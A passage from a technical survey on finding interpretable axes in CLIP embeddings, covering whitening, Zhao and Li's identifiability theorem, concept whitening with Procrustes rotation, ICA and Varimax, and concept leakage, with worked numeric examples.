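Their model, in which all the weak directions share a scale factor, supports the same conclusion. If a share t of a coordinate's variance comes from the weak directions, and the squared scale factor has variance V, the coordinate's excess kurtosis is 3t²V. For images, V is about 0.12. The weak directions carry 34% of the variance before whitening and 88% after it, so the predicted excess kurtosis is about 0.04 for raw coordinates and 0.3 for ZCA coordinates. Near-zero excess kurtosis is therefore a property of CLIP's raw coordinates, and whitening probably raises it even when the axes don't change.

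If Ahnouch and Elaachak are right about the scale factor, the higher kurtosis of the principal axes mostly doesn't mean that they are closer to single concepts, because the scale factor produces heavy tails on every weak axis, whatever the axis represents. Along the weak principal axes, the scale factor alone accounts for 0.41 of the measured kurtosis of 0.49 for images, and 0.66 of 0.70 for captions. In the smaller ViT-B/32, it accounts for a smaller share, 0.94 of 1.37.

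Dividing each whitened embedding by its length before measuring kurtosis would remove most of this effect and make comparisons between axes more informative about concepts. Even without that correction, 0.95 is far below the 15 of a pure snow axis.

### How two encoders can fix the axes

Zhao and Li get further by using both encoders. They study models that score a pair of inputs by the inner product of two separate embeddings, including CLIP, document search and several other systems. Applying an invertible linear map to one side's embeddings leaves these scores unchanged if its inverse transpose is applied to the other side's. Zhao and Li treat each way of normalising the embeddings as a restriction on these maps, and ask which maps are still possible. If the embeddings must have unit length, they can still be rotated. Setting each coordinate's variance to 1 on one side fixes only the scales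 of the coordinates.

Imagine a table of scores with a row for every image u and a column for every caption v. Like any matrix, it has a singular value decomposition:

score(u, v) = σ₁a₁(u)b₁(v) + … + σ_d a_d(u)b_d(v)

Each term pairs a pattern over images, a_k, with a pattern over captions, b_k. Zhao and Li call these patterns interaction modes. Any two different patterns on the same side have an average product of 0, and each pattern has an average square of 1. The singular values σ_k, listed in decreasing order, measure how much each pair contributes to the scores. The patterns and singular values don't depend on the axes in which CLIP stores its embeddings.

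The theorem requires the average of ggᵀ over the caption embeddings g to be the identity matrix, and the average of ffᵀ over the image embeddings f to be a diagonal matrix Λ with decreasing entries. If the singular values are all different, coordinate k of the caption embeddings is then b_k and coordinate k of the image embeddings is σ_k a_k, up to a shared sign. Zhao and Li state this for a model that fits some target score as well as possible, but the target can be a trained model's own scores.

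The proof is short. Both sets of coordinates are linear combinations of the modes, so f = Ba and g = Cb for some matrices B and C. Let S be the diagonal matrix of singular values. Then:

1. Matching the scores requires BᵀC = S.
2. The caption condition gives CCᵀ = I, so C is a rotation and B = CS.
3. The image condition gives BBᵀ = CS²Cᵀ = Λ.

A rotation can turn one diagonal matrix with distinct entries into another only by reordering the axes and flipping their signs. Because the entries of Λ are in decreasing order, the axes can't be reordered, so only their signs can change.

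To apply this to CLIP, let M_t be the average of yyᵀ over captions and M_i the average of xxᵀ over images. Multiply the captions by M_t^(-1/2) and the images by M_t^(1/2), which keeps every score. Then diagonalise

M_t^(1/2) M_i M_t^(1/2) = QΛQᵀ

and multiply both sets by Qᵀ. Apart from centring, the first step is ZCA whitening of the text. ZCA on text alone stops there. The last step supplies the missing rotation, and it needs the images.

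In the running example, the direction of the first mode depends on how the images vary, even when the captions stay the same. Let the captions have mean zero and covariance matrix M_t = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1]. If the images vary equally in all directions, the first mode lies at 45 degrees in the ZCA-whitened caption space, along the captions' first principal axis. If the images' first coordinate has twice the variance of their second, the mode lies at 38 degrees. If the second has twice the variance of the first, it lies at 52 degrees.

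The theorem also uses uncentred averages. CLIP caption embeddings share an offset that accounts for about half of their squared length, so the first mode probably reflects little more than the general level of the scores. Centring the embeddings first avoids this, but it changes the scores and therefore the modes.

### Some axes are much better determined than others

With a finite sample, how well one can find a mode depends on the gap between its squared singular value and the neighbouring ones. Zhao and Li's bound on the error is proportional to

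1/(gap × √n)

for n samples, so halving the gap requires four times as many samples. When two singular values are equal, any rotation within the plane of the two axes is equally valid, and only the plane itself is determined.

Some of CLIP's squared singular values must be close together. They add up to the average squared score, which can't exceed 1 because the scores are cosines. With 512 values, the smallest gap is therefore at most 2/(512 × 511), or about 0.000008. The number of samples required by Zhao and Li's guarantee grows with 1/gap², which is already more than ten billion here, before accounting for the desired accuracy. Such guarantees can be pessimistic, but it's hard to see how anyone could identify all 512 axes. The gaps between the leading values may be large enough to identify their axes.

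Zhao and Li trained models on artificial data with known modes and large gaps, using seven normalisation schemes with four random starts each. Under the theorem's two conditions, the learned axes matched the true modes perfectly and agreed between starts, as the theorem predicts. Under CLIP's unit-length rule, the average match was between 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect, and no other scheme exceeded 0.66.

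### What Zhao and Li found in real CLIP models

Zhao and Li then compared three pretrained models. Two are ViT-B/32 models, one from OpenAI and one trained on the public LAION-2B dataset. The third is OpenAI's RN50, whose image encoder is convolutional. The inputs were 3,136 photographs from 49 classes of CIFAR-100, text embeddings of the class names and some attribute directions. They reduced all embeddings to 32 dimensions using the images' principal axes.

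For the CLIP experiments, Zhao and Li replaced the theorem's procedure with canonical correlation analysis, which they describe as its finite-sample counterpart. Canonical correlation analysis whitens both sides and needs matched pairs, while the theorem's procedure whitens only one side, preserves the scores and needs no pairs. The two can give different axes, so the CLIP results are at best indirect evidence for the theorem. The axes may also depend a good deal on the shrinkage that Zhao and Li applied, because 49 class names are too few to estimate the text covariance well, even in 32 dimensions.

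The singular values of the OpenAI ViT-B/32 had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the LAION model and 0.98 with those of RN50. These correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they appear, because any two steeply decreasing sequences correlate highly. For example, the first 32 terms of 1/k and 1/k² have a correlation of 0.95, although the second sequence falls much faster. The normalised difference between the singular values is a more direct comparison, and it was 0.065 for the LAION model and 0.096 for RN50.

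The transfer of concept probes is more convincing. Zhao and Li trained a probe, which is a linear classifier for a concept, on one model and applied it to another. Its accuracy was 0.28 with the original coordinates and 0.92 after they fitted one rotation between the models. This fits Gupta and colleagues' results, which cover more kinds of models and more datasets.

Neither result quite proves that the axes are arbitrary. If two models had learned the same meaningful axes in a different order, raw probes would fail just as badly, and a rotation would fix them just as well. Adam works the same way when axes are reordered or their signs are flipped, so there is no reason to expect the order to match. A better test would be to check whether the fitted rotation is close to a reordering. In Zhao and Li's artificial example it wasn't, since even the best-matched axis reached only 0.65.

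Finally, they read the axes by looking at which classes scored highest:

- Axis 1 separates animals such as leopard, bear and wolf from flowers and fruit.
- Axis 2 picks out vehicles, such as bus, streetcar and train.
- Axis 3 separates plants from household objects.
- Axis 5 picks out food, such as orange, apple and sweet pepper.

These labels are sensible, but they are broad categories, and Zhao and Li had chosen the 49 classes to cover animals, vehicles, plants and household objects. Any method that looks for the main differences among those classes has a good chance of finding such categories. It is much less clear whether the same procedure would give axes for "snow" or "elderly" on ordinary captions.

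Zhao and Li measured the improvement by predicting category labels from the first six axes together. The whitened axes explained 92% of the variance in the distinction between living creatures and everything else, compared with 88% for the principal axes of the unwhitened embeddings. For natural against man-made things, the figures were 90% and 48%. The comparison shows that whitening selected a better six-dimensional subspace, but it isn't evidence about single axes, because a linear prediction from six axes is exactly as good after any rotation of those six.

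Their evidence for single axes is weaker. They report that whitening concentrates the living-creature distinction in one axis, with a t statistic of 3.1. If this is an ordinary comparison of two groups among the 49 classes, that axis explains about 17% of the variance, and the other five axes account for most of the 92%.

The whitened axes agree somewhat better between models. On a score based on which classes each axis responds to, whitening raised agreement from 0.72 to 0.77 for the two ViT-B/32 models and from 0.62 to 0.84 between the two architectures.

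### A well-determined axis can still be the wrong one

If Zhao and Li's conditions hold exactly and the gaps are large, the axes are unique. But their uniqueness follows from a statement about averages and scores that doesn't involve concepts.

If the captions and the images both have the matrix [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1] in the earlier snow and mountain coordinates, the squared singular values are 3.24 and 0.04. This large gap makes the axes easy to estimate. The first mode is snow plus mountains, and the second is snow minus mountains. A person reading the top captions would probably call the first one "alpine scenery", which is reasonable, but neither axis lets you add snow to a bus without changing the mountains.

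In CLIP, the best-determined directions may even be the least useful. Magistri and colleagues computed the singular values of the product of CLIP's two projection matrices. These values change sharply over roughly the first 50 and last 50 directions and are fairly flat in between. When they searched for similar images or similar texts with ViT-B/16 using only 50 directions at a time, 50 from the middle did far better than the top or bottom 50. The top directions seem mostly specific to text and the bottom ones to images, while the middle ones seem to carry the meaning shared by both.

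The flat stretch of singular values is a problem for finding unique axes, because the axes within it can rotate freely. These singular values come from the weights alone, and they equal Zhao and Li's only if the inputs to the two matrices are already white. The pattern could differ with real captions and images, so checking it on that data would be worthwhile before trusting the leading axes.

An axis can be reproducible without corresponding to a concept. Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026), in *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, decomposed the covariance matrices of CLIP-like models and found a set of noise directions that images and text share. These directions changed little across subsets of the data, yet removing them mostly left performance unchanged or improved it.

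## How can whitened axes be aligned with concepts chosen in advance?

Whitening does not determine the rotation of the axes, so someone who already knows which concepts they want, such as snow and mountains, can use labelled examples to choose it. Chen and colleagues introduced this idea as concept whitening, applying it to a layer inside an image classifier and then training the classifier further. CLIP users usually leave the model frozen, which makes the best rotation easy to compute but prevents the network from adapting to it.

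### Concept whitening in a trained network

Take a layer with d coordinates and k concepts, each with its own set of example images. Let m_j be the average whitened activation of the examples of concept j. Concept whitening looks for perpendicular unit vectors q₁, …, q_k that maximise

q₁·m₁ + … + q_k·m_k

These vectors are the first k columns of a rotation Q, so QᵀQ = I. The layer outputs Qᵀz instead of z, so coordinate j of the output is q_j·z. If q_j·m_j is large, examples of concept j have a high average score on axis j. Without the orthogonality constraint, each q_j would point along its own m_j.

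Training alternates between two goals. Most of the time Q stays fixed while the rest of the network learns to classify images. Every 20 batches, the rest stays fixed and Q takes a step towards better alignment:

Q ← (I + ηA/2)^(-1) (I − ηA/2) Q

Here η is the step size, and A is a matrix computed from the gradient, with Aᵀ = −A. This property makes the factor in front of Q a rotation, so Q stays a rotation after every step.

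The whitening matrix has to keep up with the changing network, so Chen and colleagues approximate ZCA with Newton's method, which needs only matrix multiplications. In its usual form, the method starts from P = I and repeats

P ← ½ (3P − P³Σ/tr(Σ))

P approaches the inverse square root of Σ/tr(Σ), and dividing P by √tr(Σ) gives W. In the running example, Σ/tr(Σ) has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.1. After five steps, P stretches the two principal axes by 1.054 and 3.154, compared with exact values of 1.054 and 3.162.

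Directions with little variance converge last, because each step can increase their scaling factor by at most 50%. A direction with a ten-thousandth of the total variance needs a factor of 100, but five steps give it at most 7.6. Stopping early therefore limits how much low-variance directions are stretched, much as Soft-ZCA does. Frozen CLIP embeddings need only one whitening matrix, so it can be computed from the exact eigenvectors.

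### What the trained networks achieved

Chen and colleagues took four pretrained networks, replaced one batch normalisation layer (which standardises coordinates without decorrelating them) in each, and trained for one more pass through Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The concepts were objects cropped from MS-COCO photographs, three at a time. The table gives the percentage of scenes classified correctly:

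| Network | Original | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6 | 53.3 |
| ResNet18 | 54.5 | 53.9 |
| ResNet50 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3 | 55.5 |

ResNet18's accuracy fell by less than half a point when the number of concepts rose from three to nine, though nine is still few for a layer with 512 axes.

An axis's purity was measured by its AUC, the probability that a random image of the concept scores higher on the axis than a random image of something else. Near the end of ResNet18, the AUC was 0.993 for "airplane", 0.966 for "person" and 0.906 for "bed". These axes were generally purer than concept directions fitted to the unmodified networks.

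In the second layer, the AUCs were only 0.818, 0.757 and 0.692, and the top images for "airplane" mostly showed white or grey objects on a blue background. So an axis labelled with a concept can track a simpler feature if that is the closest the layer can get to representing the concept.

The average cosine similarity between images of different concepts was 0.05 with concept whitening and about 0.74 in the standard network. The rotation can't have directly caused this difference, because rotations preserve cosines. It must come from whitening, the further training or both. The comparison doesn't include a network with whitening but no alignment, which would have helped to separate their effects.

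Images of the same concept also became much less alike. The ratio of between-concept to within-concept similarity fell from 0.94 to 0.35, which implies that the average cosine within a concept fell from roughly 0.8 to roughly 0.14. Concepts are better separated relative to their spread, but the representations of two airplane images are now almost perpendicular too. In a network trained with an extra loss for classifying the concepts instead of whitening, the ratio was 0.85, so learning to recognise concepts does little by itself to separate them.

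### The best rotation for frozen embeddings

Chen and colleagues call their optimisation problem NP-hard in general, and they use gradient steps. Their layers output a map of values for each axis, which they reduce to one score by max pooling and averaging, so the score isn't linear in Q. A pooled CLIP embedding is a single vector, so the objective is linear in Q and this version of the problem has an exact solution.

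Put the concept means side by side as the columns of a d × k matrix M, and take its singular value decomposition:

M = A S Bᵀ

The columns of A are k perpendicular unit vectors, B is a k × k rotation, and S is diagonal with entries s₁, …, s_k that are zero or positive. Write Q_k for the first k columns of Q and C for BᵀQ_kᵀA. The objective becomes

tr(Q_kᵀM) = tr(BᵀQ_kᵀA S) = s₁C₁₁ + … + s_kC_kk

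As in the proof that ZCA moves the data least, the sum is largest when C = I, which gives

Q_k = ABᵀ

Statisticians know this as the orthogonal Procrustes problem. The solution is unique if no concept mean is a combination of the others.

The named axes don't depend on which whitening method is applied first. Replacing ZCA with PCA whitening rotates the concept means along with the data, and Q rotates to match, so every caption's scores on the named axes stay the same. This removes the arbitrariness of the ZCA axes only for the listed concepts. With 10 concepts in 768 dimensions, the other 758 axes can still rotate freely among themselves.

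With a single concept, the solution is m₁ divided by its length, which is the discriminant readout from the earlier section. Mapped back to the raw space as a steering direction, it is the difference between the average embedding of captions with the concept and the average embedding of all captions. So whitening and rotating have no advantage over simple averaging for steering with one concept, and the rotation starts to matter only when there are two.

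### Two concepts that overlap

In the snow and mountain example, the average change that goes with snow is (0.894, 0.447) in the whitened space, and the one for mountains is (0.447, 0.894). Suppose these are the two concept means. Their cosine is 0.8, and

M = [0.894, 0.447; 0.447, 0.894]

This matrix is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, so A = B and Q = I. The ZCA axes are already the best ones here, because the raw coordinates measure the two concepts and ZCA keeps the whitened coordinates as close as possible to the raw ones.

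Even so, the snow axis isn't purely about snow:

| Direction in the whitened space | Correlation with snow | Correlation with mountains | Mountains added per unit of snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow mean (0.894, 0.447) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Aligned snow axis (1, 0) | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Pure steering direction (0.894, −0.447) | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The aligned snow axis lies exactly halfway between the best directions for detecting snow and for adding it, 26.6 degrees from each, and the mountain axis is its mirror image. The snow axis detects snow a little less well than the snow mean does, and steering along it still adds some mountains.

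Weaker overlaps change the axes much less. For "male" and "beard", whose correlation was 0.42 in the earlier example, each axis would be about 12 degrees from its concept mean and keep 98% of its length.

The compromise favors concepts with longer means, because they count for more in the objective. If the snow mean were three times as long as the mountain mean, the snow axis would be 12.5 degrees from its mean and the mountain axis would be 40.6 degrees from its own. Rare concepts can have much longer means after whitening than common ones, so their axes would tend to be closer to their means. Rescaling every concept mean to length 1 before computing the rotation avoids this.

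If the examples are a different kind of text from the captions used for whitening, the concept means all share an offset that makes them look more alike. This offset has to be subtracted first.

A network in training can also deal with overlap by moving the concept means apart, but frozen CLIP can't. Chen and colleagues suspect that full decorrelation is too strict for concepts like "airplane" and "sky". They suggest giving each broad topic a group of axes that may correlate with one another, and requiring only the topics to be uncorrelated.

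### Separating concept vectors directly

One can also leave the space alone and adjust the concept vectors. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, start from the concept directions of Pahde and colleagues, which for a yes-or-no concept amount to differences of means. They then minimise

(error in fitting the activations) + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

Each row of C is one concept vector, scaled to length 1. The second term adds up the squared cosines between different concept vectors, so it is zero when they are all perpendicular. An extra weight can concentrate the penalty on chosen pairs.

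They tested this on VGG16 and ResNet18 with CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with 40 labelled attributes, and with artificial pictures of birds. The vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular, but the average AUC usually fell slightly. In VGG16 on CelebA, AUC rose most for "pale skin" and fell most for "young". Values of α between 0.0001 and 1 worked well, but much larger ones made the AUC drop sharply.

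Erogullari and colleagues attribute the drop to the penalty dominating, which they say will probably lead to random perpendicular directions. This may be a result of how the directions were optimised. Their test of α started from random vectors, and a very strong penalty can make these perpendicular long before they point the right way. Some perpendicular sets fit the activations far better than others, and the closed-form rotation finds a good one directly.

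In CelebA, neckties and moustaches often occur together. When Erogullari and colleagues added the ordinary "necktie" vector to an image generator's encoding of a face, the new face had a tie, but often a moustache or glasses too. The adjusted vector added the tie with much less of these other features. The evidence is a handful of example faces, so it's hard to say how reliable the improvement is.

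They tested the benefit by removing each direction from a network's activations. They stamped a date on 40% of the blond training images and 0.5% of the others, so that VGG16 learned to use the stamp as a sign of blond hair. They also put a white box on half of the stamped images and a tenth of the unstamped ones. Removing the ordinary stamp direction improved accuracy slightly on stamped images but lowered it considerably on clean ones. When they removed the adjusted direction instead, the network did well on both stamped and clean images.

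This method uses the ordinary inner product of the raw space, which can be an advantage. In the running example, the raw changes that go with snow and mountains are (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). The closest perpendicular pair is (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the pure steering directions. The same operation after whitening left half a unit of mountains for every unit of snow. The raw space works better here only because the example puts the pure directions at right angles. CLIP's training doesn't guarantee this for real concepts, so it would be worth trying both.

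### Later uses of concept whitening

Concept whitening seems to reduce accuracy only slightly outside photographs too. Joseph, Kiem and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds*, used it in a network that sorts 33,520 crystal structures by how their layers stack. Accuracy was 84.9%, compared with 85.6% for batch normalisation. In a second task, on magnetism, the concepts were physical quantities, and the alignment was only moderate. The share of variance explained was about 0.6 for counts of certain electrons and 0.4 to 0.5 for the strength of magnetic coupling.

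The choice of concepts greatly affected accuracy in *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, where Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021) used a network to predict which room or victim a player would go to next in a simulated rescue mission. Accuracy was 73.0% without concept whitening and 84.0% with ten concepts. It fell to 69.2% without the three concepts about what the player had been told beforehand, and was 41.2% with only the three concepts about what the player could see.

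A rotation can't destroy information, so the low scores must come from how training went. The gain is also hard to interpret because the labels for what players had been told gave the network information that the version without concept whitening lacked, and because the test set included only about 15 of the 75 recorded missions.

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification*, handle concepts nested within others, such as "Melrose apple" within "apple". They change the objective to also reward a parent concept's examples for scoring highly on its children's axes. The objective remains linear in Q, so the solution for frozen embeddings still applies once the parent's mean, divided by its number of children, is added to each child's column of M. Their other loss, which keeps sibling concepts closer together than cousins,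 requires training.

### Concepts that leak into other axes

An axis aligned with one concept may also carry information about others, and unaligned axes may carry information about the aligned concepts. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a small network with concept whitening to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 6 by whether they were below 4. They aligned two of the layer's eight axes with "is a 1" and "is a 2", but aligned none with "is a 3".

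A second network then predicted each concept from the output of a single axis. It was over 95% accurate for all three concepts, whichever axis it used. Always answering "no" would be right about 83% of the time, but accuracy above 95% is still far too high for pure axes.

The run had passed the three checks that Chen and colleagues used, including AUCs above 0.9 for both aligned concepts. In most other runs, only one of the two concepts got a high AUC. The final layer's weights were also misleading, at 0.874 for the first concept and 0.056 for the second, although both matter equally for the task.

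Mahinpei and colleagues give two reasons for the leakage. First, the AUC uses one summary number per axis, while the rest of the network receives the axis's whole map of values, which can contain much more information. Second, uncorrelated axes can still depend on each other. Only the second reason applies to a pooled CLIP embedding, because it has a single number per axis.

Reducing the maps to single numbers doesn't seem to solve the problem completely, though. In *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) measured impurity by comparing how well the learned version of one concept predicts another concept with how well the first concept's true label predicts it. This allows for correlated concepts, so if beards really are a sign of "male", a beard axis gets no penalty for predicting "male" as well as the beard label does.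 On small artificial datasets, concept whitening leaked less with single numbers than with full maps, but it was still at least as impure as methods trained without concept labels.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. For example, a classifier that can only use listed concepts will struggle to identify reptiles if "scales" isn't on the list. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts that leaked information about the task can be useful, but treats leakage from one concept into another as always undesirable.

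The defence is weaker for concept whitening than for models that must pass all information through named concepts, because the unnamed axes can hold whatever the concept list leaves out. It is weaker still for someone who wants to add snow to a caption, because moving along the snow axis also changes anything else that axis encodes.

An advantage of frozen CLIP embeddings is that the unnamed axes can have zero correlation with every chosen concept, so that no linear readout of those axes can detect one. This happens when the examples are drawn from the same captions that determined the whitening and every caption is labelled. The covariance between the label for concept j and the whitened embedding is then proportional to m_j, and all the concept means lie in the space spanned by the named axes.

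A nonlinear readout might still detect a named concept from the unnamed axes, even though they have zero correlation with it. For example, if snowy captions vary more than others along an unnamed axis, extreme values in either direction suggest snow. A named axis can also correlate with another named concept, as the snow axis did with mountains (0.45). On new captions, the zero correlations will only be approximate.

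## Can meaningful axes be found without choosing the concepts first?

Concept whitening needs labelled examples of every concept. Without them, researchers have to choose the rotation using some other property of the data, and they have tried three. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for axes along which the embeddings are furthest from a normal distribution. Varimax looks for axes on which each input has only a few large scores. Canonical correlation analysis looks for axes on which the scores of images and their captions are most strongly correlated. With all three methods, researchers name the axes after finding them.

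### ICA and the least normal axes

ICA assumes that every embedding is a sum of independent components. After whitening, the directions of these components are perpendicular, so ICA only has to find a rotation. Sums of independent quantities are closer to a normal distribution than the quantities themselves, so ICA rotates the axes until the coordinates are as far from normally distributed as possible.

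Suppose two independent concepts each appear in 5% of captions, which gives each an excess kurtosis of about 15. In the whitened space, a direction at an angle θ to the first concept, in the plane of the two, has excess kurtosis

15 (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

This is 15 along either concept, 9.4 at 30 degrees and 7.5 halfway between them. Maximising it recovers both concepts.

The usual algorithm, FastICA, typically replaces kurtosis with a measure that depends less on a few extreme values. For an axis w and whitened embeddings z, it is

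[average of log cosh(w·z) − 0.3746]²

where 0.3746 is the average for a normal variable. FastICA starts from random axes and repeats two steps until they stop moving:

1. Replace each w with the average of z tanh(w·z), minus w times the average of 1 − tanh²(w·z).
2. Make the axes perpendicular and of length 1 again.

The order and signs of the resulting axes are arbitrary. If the whitened embeddings were exactly normally distributed, all rotations would be equally good and ICA would have no basis for choosing one. CLIP's embeddings aren't normally distributed, but part of their kurtosis comes from the wide spread of vector lengths, which affects all directions and gives little information about the right rotation.

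ICA also keeps its coordinates uncorrelated. If snow and mountains have a correlation of 0.8, it can't return a pure axis for each.

### ZCA axes in a direct comparison

In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira compared the axes of four whitening methods. They used 300-dimensional word vectors trained on 17 million words of English, not CLIP embeddings.

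For each axis, they took the five words with the highest scores and added an intruder, a word from the lower half of that axis that scored highly on some other axis. The interpretability score is the average over axes of

(average distance from the intruder to the five words) / (average distance among the five words)

A score of 1 means the intruder fits in as well as the others. They also tested how much meaning a few coordinates hold by keeping only the largest ones for each word and setting the rest to zero. The last three columns give accuracy on analogies between countries and their capitals.

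| Axes | Interpretability score | Accuracy, 1 coordinate | Accuracy, 10 coordinates | Accuracy, all 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZCA | 1.04 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| PCA | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Varimax | 1.26 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| ICA | 1.57 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The four sets of vectors differ only by a rotation, so the distance between any two words is the same in all four, and any difference in the results comes from the choice of axes.

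The scores are easier to read as cosines. If the vectors have length 1 and the intruder is perpendicular to the top words, a score of r corresponds to a cosine of about 1 − 1/r² between the top words. The cosine is then 0.08 for ZCA, 0.22 for PCA, 0.37 for Varimax and 0.59 for ICA, so the top five words on a typical ZCA axis would have hardly anything in common.

No people judged the axes. The score measures how close the top words are in the same embeddings, so it doesn't show that a person could name what they share. Still, this is the clearest direct test of ZCA axes so far, and they came last. They would probably do so with CLIP too, since its loss has no preferred axes either, but CLIP's optimiser may have introduced preferred axes that these word vectors lack.

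The gap between Varimax and ICA is a little surprising, because on whitened data Varimax amounts to maximising the total kurtosis of the coordinates, which is itself a form of ICA. The difference must come from the measure of non-normality or from how well each algorithm maximised it. FastICA scored 1.42 after 100 iterations and 1.55 after 10,000 in a separate comparison, so stopping early doesn't explain much of the gap.

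ICA also removes the dependence on the model's arbitrary coordinates that makes ZCA labels fragile. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira translated words by matching the ICA axes of separately trained English and foreign word vectors, then repeated the test after applying a random linear map to each set. Accuracy fell only from 19.5% to 18.6% with ICA, but from 85.0% to 18.7% with the best rotation fitted on known translations. Whitening undoes the random map except for a rotation, and ICA then finds the same axes again.

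### Naming ICA axes

An ICA axis gets its name from the words or images that score highest on it. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira first flip each axis so that its longer tail is positive, and rescale every whitened vector to length 1. Rescaling stops unusual inputs from ranking highest on many axes just because their vectors are long.

Named axes can also help explain why two words are similar. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, write the cosine between two words as a sum of products, one per axis. After whitening, "ultraviolet" and "light" have a cosine of 0.485 under any rotation. With ICA axes, a single axis about spectra contributes 0.296 of that total, whereas with PCA axes the total is spread over many small terms.

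They also give a rule for deciding which axes matter to a word. If a vector pointed in a random direction, each of its d coordinates would have a standard deviation of about 1/√d. In 300 dimensions, after correcting for the number of axes, a coordinate has to exceed about 0.21 to count as significant. "Ultraviolet" exceeds this threshold on the axes for spectra, chemistry and space, but not on the one for biology, where its coordinate is 0.142. The same calculation for CLIP's 768 dimensions gives a threshold of 0.14.

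### ICA on CLIP's image encoder

In their 2023 paper, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira also applied ICA to five image models, one of them a ViT-B/32 trained in the same way as CLIP on LAION-2B. Its embeddings were the 768 numbers from the layer before the last, not vectors in the shared image-text space. The researchers ran ICA separately on each model's embeddings of 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each of 1,000 classes. They then paired axes from different models whose scores correlated across the photographs.

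The axes of the CLIP-trained encoder matched those of several other image models well, and more clearly than PCA axes did. One CLIP axis responded to bottles and beer, and the corresponding axis of a separate set of English word vectors had "beer", "bottle" and "wine" near the top. Some of the other image models also matched the word vectors well despite being trained without captions, so the match can't come only from CLIP's text training.

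This is encouraging, but the evidence consists of heat maps and plots of correlations. The image models were not scored for interpretability, so CLIP has no counterpart to the 1.04 and 1.57 above. The axes were found without text, and ImageNet's class names were used only afterwards to connect photographs with words.

### Whether repeated runs of ICA agree

FastICA starts from random axes, so different runs can give different results. In *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024) ran it ten times on 300-dimensional vectors for 50,000 words. They grouped the 3,000 resulting axes into 300 clusters and scored each cluster by the average correlation between its axes minus their average correlation with all other axes.

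A score near 1 means that every run found nearly the same axis. In English, 118 of the 300 clusters scored above 0.8, compared with 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese. So between a fifth and two fifths of the axes were clearly reproducible, and a name given to one of the others might not fit any axis found in a second run.

Li and colleagues then matched the reliable axes across three languages and found 47 groups, 26 of which covered all three. They asked five people who knew the languages whether the matched axes were similar enough, and reported a kappa of 0.364, which they interpreted as fair agreement with human judgement. But kappa measures how much the raters agreed with one another, so it doesn't show how many of the matches they accepted.

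Different models also share only some of their axes. The 2024 study of cosine similarity found over 100 axes with the same meaning in GloVe word vectors and four language models, all of which have 768 dimensions.

For CLIP captions, the main worry is sample size. The word vectors had about 167 samples per dimension, and matching that in 768 dimensions would take about 128,000 captions. CLIP experiments commonly use 5,000 captions, which is only about 6.5 per dimension. With so few, ICA can find axes along which the data look highly non-normal by chance.

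If there are only as many captions as dimensions, whitening makes all the captions perpendicular. ICA can then give each caption its own axis, on which that caption has a large score and every other caption has a score of zero. The kurtosis would be as high as possible even though the axes would be meaningless.

*Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this problem with modern text-embedding models. On datasets of 80 to 5,000 text pairs, ICA with many components failed to converge or gave no clear signal, and it worked best with 32 or 64 components. In one multilingual model, most of the average difference between English sentences and their French translations then fell on a single component, but another model had no such component. Reducing CLIP caption embeddings to their leading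 principal axes first would also make ICA more stable, but could lose concepts with little variance.

### The components are not independent

ICA makes the coordinates as independent as a rotation can, which may not be very independent. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured what is left for each pair of axes i and j with

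average of sᵢ²sⱼ²

where sᵢ and sⱼ are a word's scores on the two axes. For independent axes this equals 1. In the 300-dimensional English word vectors, it was 1.93 for an axis about dishes and one about beer, and 2.32 for DNA and acids. For dishes and statesmen it was 0.99.

The excess comes from words that belong to both topics. For example, "ribose" and "deoxyribose" score highly on both the DNA and acid axes. All of these pairs are uncorrelated, so whitening can't remove this kind of dependence.

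Oyama and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to judge whether an axis was more closely related to its most dependent partner or to a weakly dependent one. The model selected the most dependent partner in 69% of comparisons and the weakly dependent one in 27%. When the fifth most dependent partner was used instead, the figures were 56.5% and 40.5%. The dependence that remains between axes is therefore meaningful, and people who read the axes one at a time will miss it.

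In CLIP, some of this dependence would come from vector lengths instead. If all axes share a scale factor, as in Ahnouch and Elaachak's model, every pair of axes scores above 1 regardless of meaning. Based on their figures for the weak directions, the baseline for captions would be about 1.2, unless one first rescales the whitened embeddings to length 1.

### A test for structure that a rotation would destroy

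Before interpreting any rotation of CLIP embeddings, it makes sense to check that the rotation matters. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, developed a test for this:

1. Put the image embeddings in the rows of a matrix A, rescale it to limit the effect of outliers, and compute its singular value decomposition, A = UDVᵀ.
2. Keep the first k columns of U except the very first, which mostly reflects the mean. The remaining columns are close to PCA-whitened coordinates.
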